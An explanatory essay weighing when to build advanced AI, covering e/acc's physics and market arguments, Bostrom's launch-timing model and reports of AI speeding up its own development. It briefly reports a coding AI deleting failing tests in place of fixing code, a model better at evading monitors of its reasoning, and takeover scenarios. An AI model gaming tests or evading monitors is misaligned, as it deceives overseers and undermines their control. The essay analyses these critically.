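# Racing toward advanced AI: the accelerationist case, the precautionary case and the Great Filter argument

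## The dispute and the terms it uses

Several companies are trying to build advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Some are aiming for superintelligence, which would be far beyond any person. People who think these companies may succeed disagree sharply about how soon they should do so.

Some people believe that delaying advanced AI would deny the dying a cure. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that did as people asked might speed up medicine enough to save many who would otherwise die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares the choice to considering bypass surgery for severe heart disease, where the operation may kill the patient but the disease will if untreated. Others believe that building advanced AI would gamble with everyone's life. Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy argued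 in a 2023 article that building superintelligence is riskier than Russian roulette, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state their view in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The two comparisons differ over what happens to someone who declines. A person who puts the revolver down walks away healthy, while a patient who refuses the operation dies anyway, a little later. Each person now alive really is in something like the patient's position. It is much less clear that humanity is. A species replaces its members as they die, and whether it has a fatal condition depends on how likely wars, pandemics and other disasters are to finish it off. (There is also the matter of consent: a patient chooses surgery for herself, and a company that launches a superintelligence chooses for everybody.)

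An accelerationist in this debate holds that advanced AI should arrive sooner than it would by default, or at least that nobody should slow it down. The term has a different meaning in far-right "militant accelerationism", whose supporters call for violence to hasten the collapse of society. The precautionary position is that advanced AI should be delayed until there is good evidence that it will not cause an irreversible disaster.

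### Four questions

Much of the argument mixes four questions: whether to build advanced AI at all, when to launch it, how quickly to develop it before then, and whether to speed up because rivals do.

Most of the disagreement is about when and under what conditions to build advanced AI, since hardly anyone argues that it should never be built. Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, and the treaty they propose has no end date. But Bostrom reads even them as seeming to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

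The launch date and the speed of the work are different things, though they are easy to confuse because slower work usually means a later launch. Two plans might both launch in 2032. Under one, developers reach the necessary capability in 2032 and deploy at once. Under the other, they reach it in 2030 and spend two years testing the finished system before deploying it. The second plan requires faster research, but its risk may differ a great deal from the first's, because researchers can learn things from the actual system that they cannot learn from its weaker predecessors. The speed can also change without anyone choosing a launch date. Export controls on chips, taxes on data centres and laws that make layoffs harder would all tend to slow AI down, whatever their purpose.

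An AI race is competition in which each developer or state goes faster, or takes less care, because it fears that a rival will finish first. Someone can want AI soon without wanting a race. A woman with a 1-in-40 chance of dying in any given year, the average Bostrom assumes for people alive today, might hope for advanced AI within five years because she expects it to cure whatever would otherwise kill her. Two companies are ready to launch, and both would like three more months of testing, which would cut the chance of a disaster that kills everyone from 10% to 5%. If each skips the testing for fear of the other, the woman avoids a roughly 0.6% risk of dying during those three months but takes on five extra percentage points of risk from the launch. She does not care which company wins, and would gladly see both required to wait the three months. She could consistently oppose a thirty-year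 ban, which at the same yearly hazard would leave her a slightly less than even chance of living to see the launch.

### The risks, and whose interests count

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. A coding system is misaligned in a small way if its users want working software and it deletes failing tests instead of fixing the program.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have become. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would qualify even if it killed no one. The Great Filter also concerns this kind of failure. It is the idea that some step on the way to a lasting, spacefaring civilisation almost always goes wrong. Bostrom's figures for AI risk refer to human extinction alone, so someone who gives a higher probability of existential catastrophe, under this broader definition,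 may not be disagreeing with him.

Transition risk is the one-off chance that the launch of advanced AI ends in catastrophe, such as a 10% chance that the first superintelligence wipes out humanity. Background risk is the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from everything else before the launch, such as an engineered pandemic. Waiting may reduce transition risk if safety research makes progress, but background risk accumulates in the meantime. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, therefore concludes that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of the other existential risks, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is comparatively low.

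The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, a century's delay that made humanity's survival much more likely would still be a bad choice if everyone now alive died waiting. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what we do, so the loss from extinction would include every later generation that might have followed, as well as the roughly eight billion people now alive.

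Some invented numbers show how much hangs on this. Suppose that launching today carries a transition risk of 10%, and that ten years of safety work would bring it down to 7%. Let the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other sources be 0.1%. The chance that humanity comes through is then 90% if it launches today, and 0.999¹⁰ × 0.93, or about 92%, if it waits. Waiting wins. Now ask the same question for one average person, whose background risk is ordinary death at 2.5% a year. Her chance of reaching the far side alive is 90% with a launch today and 0.975¹⁰ × 0.93, or about 72%, with a launch in ten years. Waiting loses badly, and nothing about the AI has changed. (The sum is crude, since it gives her no credit for the years she lives while she waits.)

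Bostrom states that he works from the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later. His conclusions are therefore about what would be prudent for people now alive. A reader who cares about future generations can accept his reasoning and still want to wait longer.

### From "as fast as possible" to "never without proof of safety"

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and co-founder of effective accelerationism (e/acc), is at the accelerationist end of the dispute. His movement, named in 2022, treats faster technological progress, above all in AI, as a moral aim. A more modest position is that nobody should slow AI development down. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia is one example. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists him with President Trump among those who rejected a call in 2026 for AI companies to slow down together.

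Bostrom argues that developers should move quickly towards advanced AI and then be ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before full deployment. His motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

The call that Huang rejected came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei wants the whole industry to develop AI more slowly so that safety measures can catch up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his essay of 12 September alongside an outside finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The contrast may be awkward for Amodei, but a developer might also behave this way if it wanted everyone to slow down and did not want to do so alone.

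Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, goes further. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, and thinks that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months on the present course. Yudkowsky and Soares, with their open-ended treaty, are at the slow end. The burden of proof shifts between the fast end, where those who want delay have to show that there is a danger, and the slow end, where the builders have to show that there is none.

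Two people can be far apart on this line for different reasons. They may disagree about the odds of doom, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider almost certain and someone else might put at 5%. Or they may agree on the odds but disagree about whose interests count, or about whether a pause would work in practice. Evidence about AI systems can help with the first kind of disagreement but does little for the second.

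### The state of AI in late 2026

OpenAI launched its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, on 17 November 2026. It designed Astra for long professional jobs such as building a valuation workbook (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). On a benchmark that uses real spreadsheets and reports, Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five independent attempts, by OpenAI's own figures. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and in some tests it is better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. In *AI #196*, thezvi also reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. This is one commentator's account, and it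 deserves caution until number theorists have checked the result.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, began a public argument over whether AI already speeds up its own development. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. Their main public evidence is an index that pools Anthropic's benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Most of this comes from AI helping human researchers. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes METR's caution that AI cannot yet make highly significant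 contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

METR's estimate that the pace of improvement has about doubled depends on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, using a different method that Rodriguez describes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). One of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run. Such runs usually bring a one-off jump, and the underlying trend is less steep once Ord allows for it. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the benchmark trend was never METR's main reason for its estimate, only the part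 of its reasoning that Anthropic did not redact.

nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different objection, accepting the doubling but disputing its cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024 and still running, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling in 2024, when companies began training models at scale to reason through problems and AI agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, and may be showing it only now. This seems the most serious public objection, because it explains the same curve without self-acceleration, and the evidence that might answer it is largely redacted.

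In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that benchmarks track real work. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than benchmark trends imply, and that the gap widened between June and October. He uses almost no data from Anthropic, so his argument applies more to the forecasts people build on METR's finding than to the finding itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) stresses METR's close ties to the industry and Anthropic's upcoming stock-market listing. He calls the report "commissioned", which overstates the case because METR says it took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

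Some acceleration at Anthropic looks hard to deny. AI's share of that acceleration is the least well-supported number in the dispute, and it matters a good deal. On METR's estimates, AI adds about 0.8 of a year's progress to each calendar year. Using Ord's slope instead of METR's, with AI's share still at 80%, lowers the addition to about 0.3 of a year.

Anthropic set a warning line at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it said that its models had not reached that line. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the line. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic now says it has crossed the line, in the latest filing for its stock-market listing. The company has promised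 to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by that point, but so far says only that it is evaluating the implications.

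## Effective accelerationism and its arguments from physics and markets

Effective accelerationists think it is good news if AI has begun to speed up its own development. Besides sharing the common hopes for cures and wealth, the founders of e/acc claim that physics supports their view and that the future might still be good if AI replaced humanity.

### Where the movement came from

The older accelerationism comes from Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land sees capitalism as a process that runs itself without human control. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) discusses an essay on Land by the philosopher Vincent Lê. On Lê's reading, Land expects capitalism to end in human extinction and an artificial superintelligence, and does not see this as a reason to stop.

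Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in May 2022. Its name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and whose members often worry about AI. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the founder who posted as "Beff Jezos" admits that his announcement was partly a joke. That July, Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, set out their reasoning more seriously in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Verdon, who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

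The movement had a rich backer in the investor Marc Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of markets and technology, and lists Land, Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints". But Andreessen insists that the machine works for people, which is nearly the opposite of Land's view.

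Neither Verdon nor Andreessen seems to have softened their views since. Verdon's company, Extropic, designs a new kind of chip for AI. In a July 2026 interview, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, he spent almost 23 minutes on the physics behind the movement, and another chapter is titled "Accelerate or Die". On New Year's Day 2026, Andreessen's firm re-released the 2023 podcast *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, which is about his manifesto.

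Their politics have become more partisan. The New Atlantis reported an early, informal poll in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right. Andreessen has since moved from the Democrats to the Republicans. According to Lê, he did so because he thought a Democratic government was trying to dictate terms to Silicon Valley. In November 2026 Verdon accused the Democratic Party of allying with "Islamo-Communists" to destroy the United States. Both men would profit if the world built AI faster, though that does not make their arguments wrong.

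### The argument from physics

Free energy is energy that can do useful work, such as the chemical energy in wood. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out into forms that no longer can. Jezos and bayeslord use both ideas, and their argument goes like this:

1. Matter with a steady supply of outside energy tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. The physicist Jeremy England's name for this is dissipative adaptation.
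2. Life is an example, because organisms that copy themselves use up more energy. Intelligence is another, because it helps organisms to find energy. Companies, states and markets do the same thing on a larger scale.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations.
4. People should help this process along and speed it up.

The claim about matter draws on a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. The theorem compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

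P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the total entropy the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. The pieces of an egg that falls off a table never jump back up and reassemble, because breaking produces a lot of entropy.

Jezos and bayeslord need something different. They want to compare two futures, one of which captures more energy than the other. To do that, write the equation once for future A and once for future B, and divide:

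P(A) / P(B) = [P(A backward) / P(B backward)] × e^((ΔS(A) − ΔS(B))/k)

The exponential favours whichever future produces more entropy, but the term in square brackets can outweigh it. Suppose A produces 10k more entropy than B, which favours A by a factor of about 22,000. If a high barrier makes A's backward version a million times less likely than B's, B is still about 45 times likelier than A. This is why a log can sit in a woodshed for years until somebody lights it, even though burning it would produce far more entropy. England's idea may help explain how lifelike order gets started, but the theorem does not show that the universe "exponentially favors" whatever captures the most energy.

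Evolution favors organisms that leave more descendants, and although all living things run on free energy, using more of it only sometimes helps them do that. Cave fish have lost their eyes, which take a lot of energy to maintain, and some bacteria survive hard times as spores that use almost no energy. Energy use is also a poor guide to intelligence. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a thousandth of what a domestic boiler uses.

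There is also a change of subject partway through the notes. Near the start, successful matter turns free energy into entropy. By the time Jezos and bayeslord reach their moral conclusion, successful civilisations turn free energy into "utility". Entropy is a physical quantity, and a forest fire produces plenty of it. Utility is whatever somebody finds worth having, and physics has no unit for that. (If the universe strongly favoured big, energy-hungry civilisations, it would also be odd that nobody has found any sign of one. The Great Filter argument starts from that puzzle.)

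Even if all the physics were right, it would not follow that anyone should help. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about what *is* the case do not establish what people *ought* to do unless someone adds a value to them. A reader's comment under the notes illustrates this with a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but says it is the "will of the universe" that she should die and that her nitrogen and phosphorus should nourish younger living things. Even if he is right about the nitrogen, her family would still look for another doctor to treat her.

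It is unclear what going against the universe would involve, because a government that shuts down a data centre obeys the laws of thermodynamics just as the company that built it does.

The argument also gives no reason to hurry. Thermodynamics determines which way a process can go and how much work anyone can get out of it, but the speed depends on other things, such as barriers and catalysts. A log gives off about the same heat whether it burns tonight or in ten years. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a ten-year delay uses up one part in 500 million of that time. Someone who wanted civilisation to capture as much free energy as possible would care much more about whether it survives to use the rest than about the delay, unless she thought that AI could carry on just as well without people.

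The best accelerationist reply drops the attempt to derive values from physics and starts from something nearly everyone already wants, which is for life and consciousness to last. Whatever people value needs someone or something to sustain it, and societies that stop growing tend to lose out to those that keep growing. So anyone who wants a value to survive has reason to attach it to something that grows. Jezos and bayeslord suggest as much when they argue that an adaptive civilisation will outperform a static one over a long enough period.

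This is a respectable argument, and it avoids Hume's objection because it starts from something people want. It counts against freezing technology for good, but much less against a three-year delay to test a dangerous system, which would hardly make a civilisation static. Competition also selects for growth, whatever values the winners hold, so a society that handed everything over to fast-growing machines to preserve its values might keep growing but lose those values. Whether someone who slows down for a few years loses out depends on what rival people and states do, not on entropy.

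### The argument from markets

The market argument does not depend on physics, and it is the better of the two. Andreessen takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People on the spot know what a hospital is short of or which part of a factory keeps breaking, but a central planner does not. Prices and competition put this scattered knowledge to use without anyone collecting it, so Andreessen calls the market a "discovery machine".

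Jezos and bayeslord also expect central control to go badly because regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system, information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy, and corruption at the top affects everyone below. They would rather have many people try many things, and in support they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness in a population rises faster when fitness varies more between its members.

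For most of what AI companies do, this seems right. If ten firms sell AI bookkeepers and three of the products make too many mistakes, customers leave those three firms, which then improve their products or close. The other seven copy whatever worked best. An official who had to approve a single design in advance would probably have picked a worse one. Trying things also reveals problems that nobody would have thought to look for. The New Atlantis describes effective accelerationists as believing that "we will only learn by doing", and Bostrom partly agrees when he argues for testing a finished system before deploying it.

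But the bookkeeping market works because its failures are survivable. Similarly, Fisher's theorem describes a population in which the unfit leave fewer descendants while the fit survive and reproduce. If one unfit member could kill all the others, more variation would no longer be safe.

Suppose twenty companies each launch a superintelligence, and each launch has an independent 2% chance of killing everyone. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Trying more things is an advantage only when people can keep the good results and discard the bad ones, and after one such disaster nobody would be left to switch to the nineteen careful companies. The total risk would be only 2% if all twenty launches would either fail for the same reason or not fail at all. It would also be below 33% if the first safe superintelligence could stop the others from doing harm.

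The market also gives companies the wrong incentives about such a risk. Andreessen argues that innovation is a kind of philanthropy, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create. That finding is even a reason to subsidise innovation, since companies will do too little of something when most of the benefit goes to other people. But the harm can also fall on other people. If a company ended the world, its owners would lose their investment and their lives, but that would be a tiny part of the total loss.

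An accelerationist can answer that weaker systems would cause smaller accidents before any catastrophe, and that developers would learn from them. That may well happen, and if it does, the market argument regains much of its strength. But this answer assumes that dangerous failures would look like larger versions of minor ones. If a system behaved well while it was weak and badly once it was strong, its developers would wrongly conclude from its early behavior that it was safe. The answer also assumes that developers would stop to fix the causes of the accidents, even though a rival may be a month behind.

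The stronger answer is that regulation can be a permanent mistake too. Large companies can often turn rules to their own advantage, which economists call regulatory capture. A safety process that costs $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million, but only 0.025% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion. The New Atlantis notes that some onlookers suspect the big AI laboratories of seeking this advantage when they ask for regulation. An effective accelerationist is likely to suspect the same of Amodei's call for a slowdown. Worse, an authority strong enough to stop anyone in the world from training a powerful AI could, in the wrong hands, create a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

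Anyone who wants a global ban has to take this argument about power seriously, but leaving AI unregulated would not necessarily keep power spread out. Training the most advanced models already costs more than nearly any start-up can raise, and in a completely free market, a company that reached superintelligence first might end up with more power than any regulator. The burden on start-ups is also fairly easy to avoid, since a rule can apply only to the largest training runs. The argument therefore supports narrow rules over broad ones, with checks on whoever enforces them. Whether it supports having no rules at all depends on whether regulatory capture is more likely than a reckless launch and harder to undo. Neither Jezos and bayeslord nor Andreessen tries to compare the two.

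Andreessen's manifesto does not discuss particular rules. Fortune (2023) points out that it mentions regulation only to condemn regulatory capture, and that it leaves out centuries of market crashes. Those crashes show that thousands of independent firms can make the same mistake at once, even with their own money at stake. But economies recover from crashes, so crashes do not show how a market would handle an irreversible disaster.

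Andreessen attacks the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from anything that might cause serious harm, even before there is proof. His example is nuclear power. President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear plants in the United States by 2000, but the country did not build them. Andreessen blames the principle for this and for a lot of needless suffering. He writes that its inventors wanted to prevent nuclear power, though historians usually trace it to West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Excessive caution does have victims, and they are easy to overlook because nobody can point to them. However, a reactor accident leaves survivors who can investigate it and build a safer reactor. Nuclear power shows that regulators can be too strict about dangers of that sort, but it is a poor guide to a danger that would leave no one to investigate.

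### Whether AI successors would be enough

All of this assumes that human extinction would be a disaster. Andreessen thinks it would be, and he wants machines that serve people and a population of 50 billion or more. Jezos and bayeslord are less attached to the human species. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will have to move into non-biological hardware if it is to spread to the stars. The New Atlantis reports that both founders have also repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. Anyone who holds both views has to decide what to do when they conflict.

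Jezos and bayeslord compare loyalty to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. They add that humans would not exist if every earlier species had feared its successors. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks that only *Homo sapiens* could matter, but it doesn't show that the next successor would be a good one. Evolution has also turned free-living animals into parasites, and most lineages have died out. It is hard to see why anyone should want a superintelligence that covered the galaxy in computers to calculate more digits of pi, even though it would be clever and use a great deal of energy.

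Consciousness is the obvious candidate for what could make a successor worth having, since without it nobody would be there to enjoy anything. Philosophers use "zombie" to mean a being that acts intelligently but has no experiences. Jezos and bayeslord write that there is no need to worry about creating highly intelligent zombies, because conscious minds would outcompete them.

They give almost no argument for this, and it fits badly with their suggestion elsewhere in the notes that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale. If that were true, there could be no highly intelligent zombies to outcompete. If such zombies are possible, more scale does not guarantee consciousness, and the argument depends entirely on conscious systems outcompeting them.

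Competition can select AI systems only for what they do and what they cost to run. If two systems do the same work on the same electricity, customers have no reason to prefer the one that feels something, and usually can't tell which one it is. Competition would therefore favor consciousness only if it made a system better or cheaper. Perhaps consciousness has a similar benefit in animals, which would explain why they evolved it. But it may only have been a good solution for brains made of neurons, just as birds fly by flapping their wings but airliners fly without doing so. Chess programs already beat every human player, though hardly anyone thinks they are conscious.

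Timing is also a problem. Even if zombies would lose to conscious minds in a fair contest lasting a thousand years, a zombie superintelligence that wiped out humanity next year would have no conscious competitors left.

To make the claim believable, researchers would first need a reliable way to tell whether a machine is conscious, and the leading theories of consciousness currently disagree about which machines would qualify. Researchers could then compare pairs of AI systems with the same computing power and training, one with the features that produce consciousness and one without, though nobody has yet run such an experiment. The conscious systems would have to do better across many kinds of work, and keep doing better after engineers had tried hard to find an unconscious substitute.

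Even if AI successors were conscious, that would not be enough to justify replacing humanity, because conscious beings can suffer, as pigs in factory farms do. Animals evolved the capacity for pain because it helps keep them alive, and competition between AI systems might likewise produce minds that are very capable and miserable. So someone who is content for AI to replace humanity also needs evidence about what its successors would feel and want. The utilitarian case for such successors does not rely on thermodynamics, but it needs that evidence just as much.

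## The cost of delay to people now alive

Death might be a reason to hurry toward superintelligence, although physics and markets give little reason to. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, most of them from illnesses that a superintelligence might learn to cure. In response to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom points out that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, only later.

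In Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, a sensible patient would ask how dangerous the operation is today, whether a better surgeon will be available next year, how quickly the disease is getting worse, and how good life would be afterwards. He puts numbers on all of these.

### Launching now or never

He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 more years, which is world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30), rounded. With it, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people of about that age in rich countries have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any given year, and someone who kept that chance for good would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once,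 launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

The limit is so high because success would give people 35 times as many years as they now have left. Even with a 90% chance of death, they would live another 140 years on average. The limit would still be 80% if success brought only 200 years. But if ageing turned out to be incurable and success brought only 60 years, rather than the 40 people already have, the limit would drop to 33%. It would rise to 67% if those 60 years were twice as good as life is now.

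### Waiting for a safer launch

The real choice is when to launch, because safety research may lower the transition risk. Before the launch, a person's yearly chance of dying is m0, which Bostrom sets at 1/40. After a successful launch, it is m1, or 1/1,400. Let p be the current transition risk and k the yearly rate at which research reduces it. If k is 10%, a risk of 50% falls by about five percentage points in the first year.

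Here is a simplified derivation of when to stop waiting. Measure everything as a share of the long life that a successful launch would bring, which lasts 1/m1 years on average. Waiting a little longer then has these effects, per year of waiting:

- The launch becomes safer, which is worth kp.
- The person lives through the year, which is worth m1, because it is one year out of 1/m1.
- She may die before the launch, with probability m0. This costs her the long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is m0(1 − p).

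Waiting is worth it as long as kp + m1 is greater than m0(1 − p). Solving for p, she should launch once

p ≤ (m0 − m1) / (k + m0)

In his Appendix A, Bostrom writes out the expected years of life for every possible launch date and finds the maximum. With p0 as the risk today, his best date is

t = (1/k) × ln[p0(m0 + k) / (m0 − m1)]

This is exactly how long a risk of p0 takes to fall to the threshold above, so the two methods agree.

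At k = 10% the threshold is about 19%. If the risk today is 50%, it takes about 9.5 years to get there, and if it is 20%, it takes three and a half months. The table in Bostrom's LessWrong version has 9.4 years and 8.1 months, because he takes 10% progress to mean that exactly 90% of the risk remains after a year, which makes k about 10.5%. (LessWrong is a forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years.)

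Suppose the risk is 50% today and everyone waits the 9.5 years. An average person then has a 79% chance of being alive at the launch and an 81% chance of surviving it, or 64% overall, compared with 50% if the launch happened today. If everyone waited 30 years instead, the risk at launch would be only 2.5%, but she would probably have died by then, and her overall chance would be 46%.

These are some of Bostrom's results for different starting risks and rates of safety progress:

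| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(His full table also gives 14.3 years for a risk of 95% and progress of 1%. That looks like a slip, since his formula gives 31.4.)

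Someone facing a 50% risk should launch at once when safety research is going badly, because the deaths during a delay outweigh the reduction in risk. At 1% progress, a year's wait lowers the risk by only half a percentage point. During that year 2.5% of people die, and the launch would have saved half of them, so the loss from waiting is 1.25 points. As k approaches zero, the threshold rises to 97% and the timing problem turns back into the choice between now and never. But if researchers had made almost no progress, it would also be fair to doubt that they could tell a 50% risk from a 90% one.

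### Too many deaths

Bostrom's 2.5% annual risk of death implies about 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the 170,000 he cites himself. The mismatch arises because he gives everyone the same constant risk of dying, while most real people die old. A population with a constant risk can have the same average of 40 years left as the real one, but far more of its members die in the first decade.

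This simplification, which Bostrom made for convenience, matters a good deal for advice about short delays. The actual death rate is about 0.8% a year. If m0 is set to 0.8%, the threshold at 10% progress falls from 19% to about 6.5%. The wait grows from 9.5 years to about 20 if the risk today is 50%, and from a few months to about 11 years if it is 20%. The true waits would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older. The 97% limit barely changes.

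People also differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 1% chance of dying in the next ten years, and in that time progress of 10% a year would cut a 20% risk to about 7%, so she should wait. Her great-grandfather, who has a 10% chance of dying this year, should want to launch as soon as the risk is below about 50%.

### Impatience, caution and priority to the worst off

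The calculations so far value a year of life in the thirty-third century as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, the 40 years that people have now are worth about 18, and the 1,400 years are worth about 33. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the current one, rather than 35 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk when the choice is to launch now or never falls from 97% to 44%.

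In Bostrom's results, discounting can lead to a long delay when safety research is slow. With a 50% risk and 1% progress in safety research, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching now to waiting 29 years. This conflicts with his statement that discounting rarely leads to very long delays unless the rate is quite high.

A better life after the launch favors launching earlier. If it were twice as good as life today, the limit would go back up to 72% and the 29-year wait would disappear. An impatient person may then want to launch *sooner*, because waiting postpones the better life. But at 10% progress, even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch if the risk were above about 34%, because a short wait would make people more likely to live to enjoy it.

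Most people are also cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would toss a coin to double their remaining years if tails meant immediate death. To represent this, Bostrom raises the value of a life to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as good, so a person would want about a 60% chance of heads before tossing the coin. Adding this caution to the 3% discount rate and the doubled quality of life lengthens the wait at a 50% risk and 10% progress from 6.7 years to 8.4. The risk at launch is still about 21%.

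The 0.74 comes from how people value lives of ordinary length. Applying it to a gamble between 1,400 years of life and the death of everyone a person knows is a large extrapolation. If people are much more cautious about such a gamble than about their own health, the launch should come later and at a lower risk.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier again. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a bad launch, and the old and sick are less able to wait for a better one. However, this depends on who counts as badly off. On what he calls the "full cup" view, a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and extra years add little. The worst off would then include the young, who might die in a failed launch before they had lived much, and the best date would be considerably later.

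Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the pain and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a 1998 survey by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The survey is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence that they would accept a 20% chance of everyone dying to do so, particularly if they have grandchildren.

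### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The calculations above assume that safety research progresses at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks it would speed up sharply once developers had a finished system to study, and then slow down as they ran out of easy problems. In one of his scenarios, advanced AI is ten years away, and research reduces the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

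A year of waiting before the system exists therefore removes 5% of the risk, while the first year of waiting afterwards removes about 43%. If the time available for waiting is limited, it is better used after the system exists, which is the reasoning behind Bostrom's motto. If the risk today were 50%, his best plan in this scenario would be to skip the ten years, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years once the system is finished.

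On his mortality figure, that plan gives an average person a 72% chance of surviving until the launch and through it. If developers took the full ten years and then paused for the same 1.3 years, that chance would fall to 64%. The slow schedule gives humanity better odds, however, because the launch would succeed 84% of the time, compared with 74% on the fast schedule.

With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, the slow schedule becomes better for the average person too, at about 77% versus 73%. Impatience for a much better life could make the faster schedule better again. The "swift" half of the motto therefore depends on the death rate and on how impatient people are.

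The case for arriving quickly also depends on a burst of safety progress once researchers have the finished system. Bostrom assumes this burst without measuring it, and gives it the same size however quickly developers arrive. But researchers might need the lessons of ten years' work on weaker systems to make good use of those first few months. If they hurried, they might not know what to look for in the finished system. The advice to pause once the system exists, "slow to berth", seems better supported. Such a pause is a good use of time as long as a month with the real system teaches researchers much more than a month without it.

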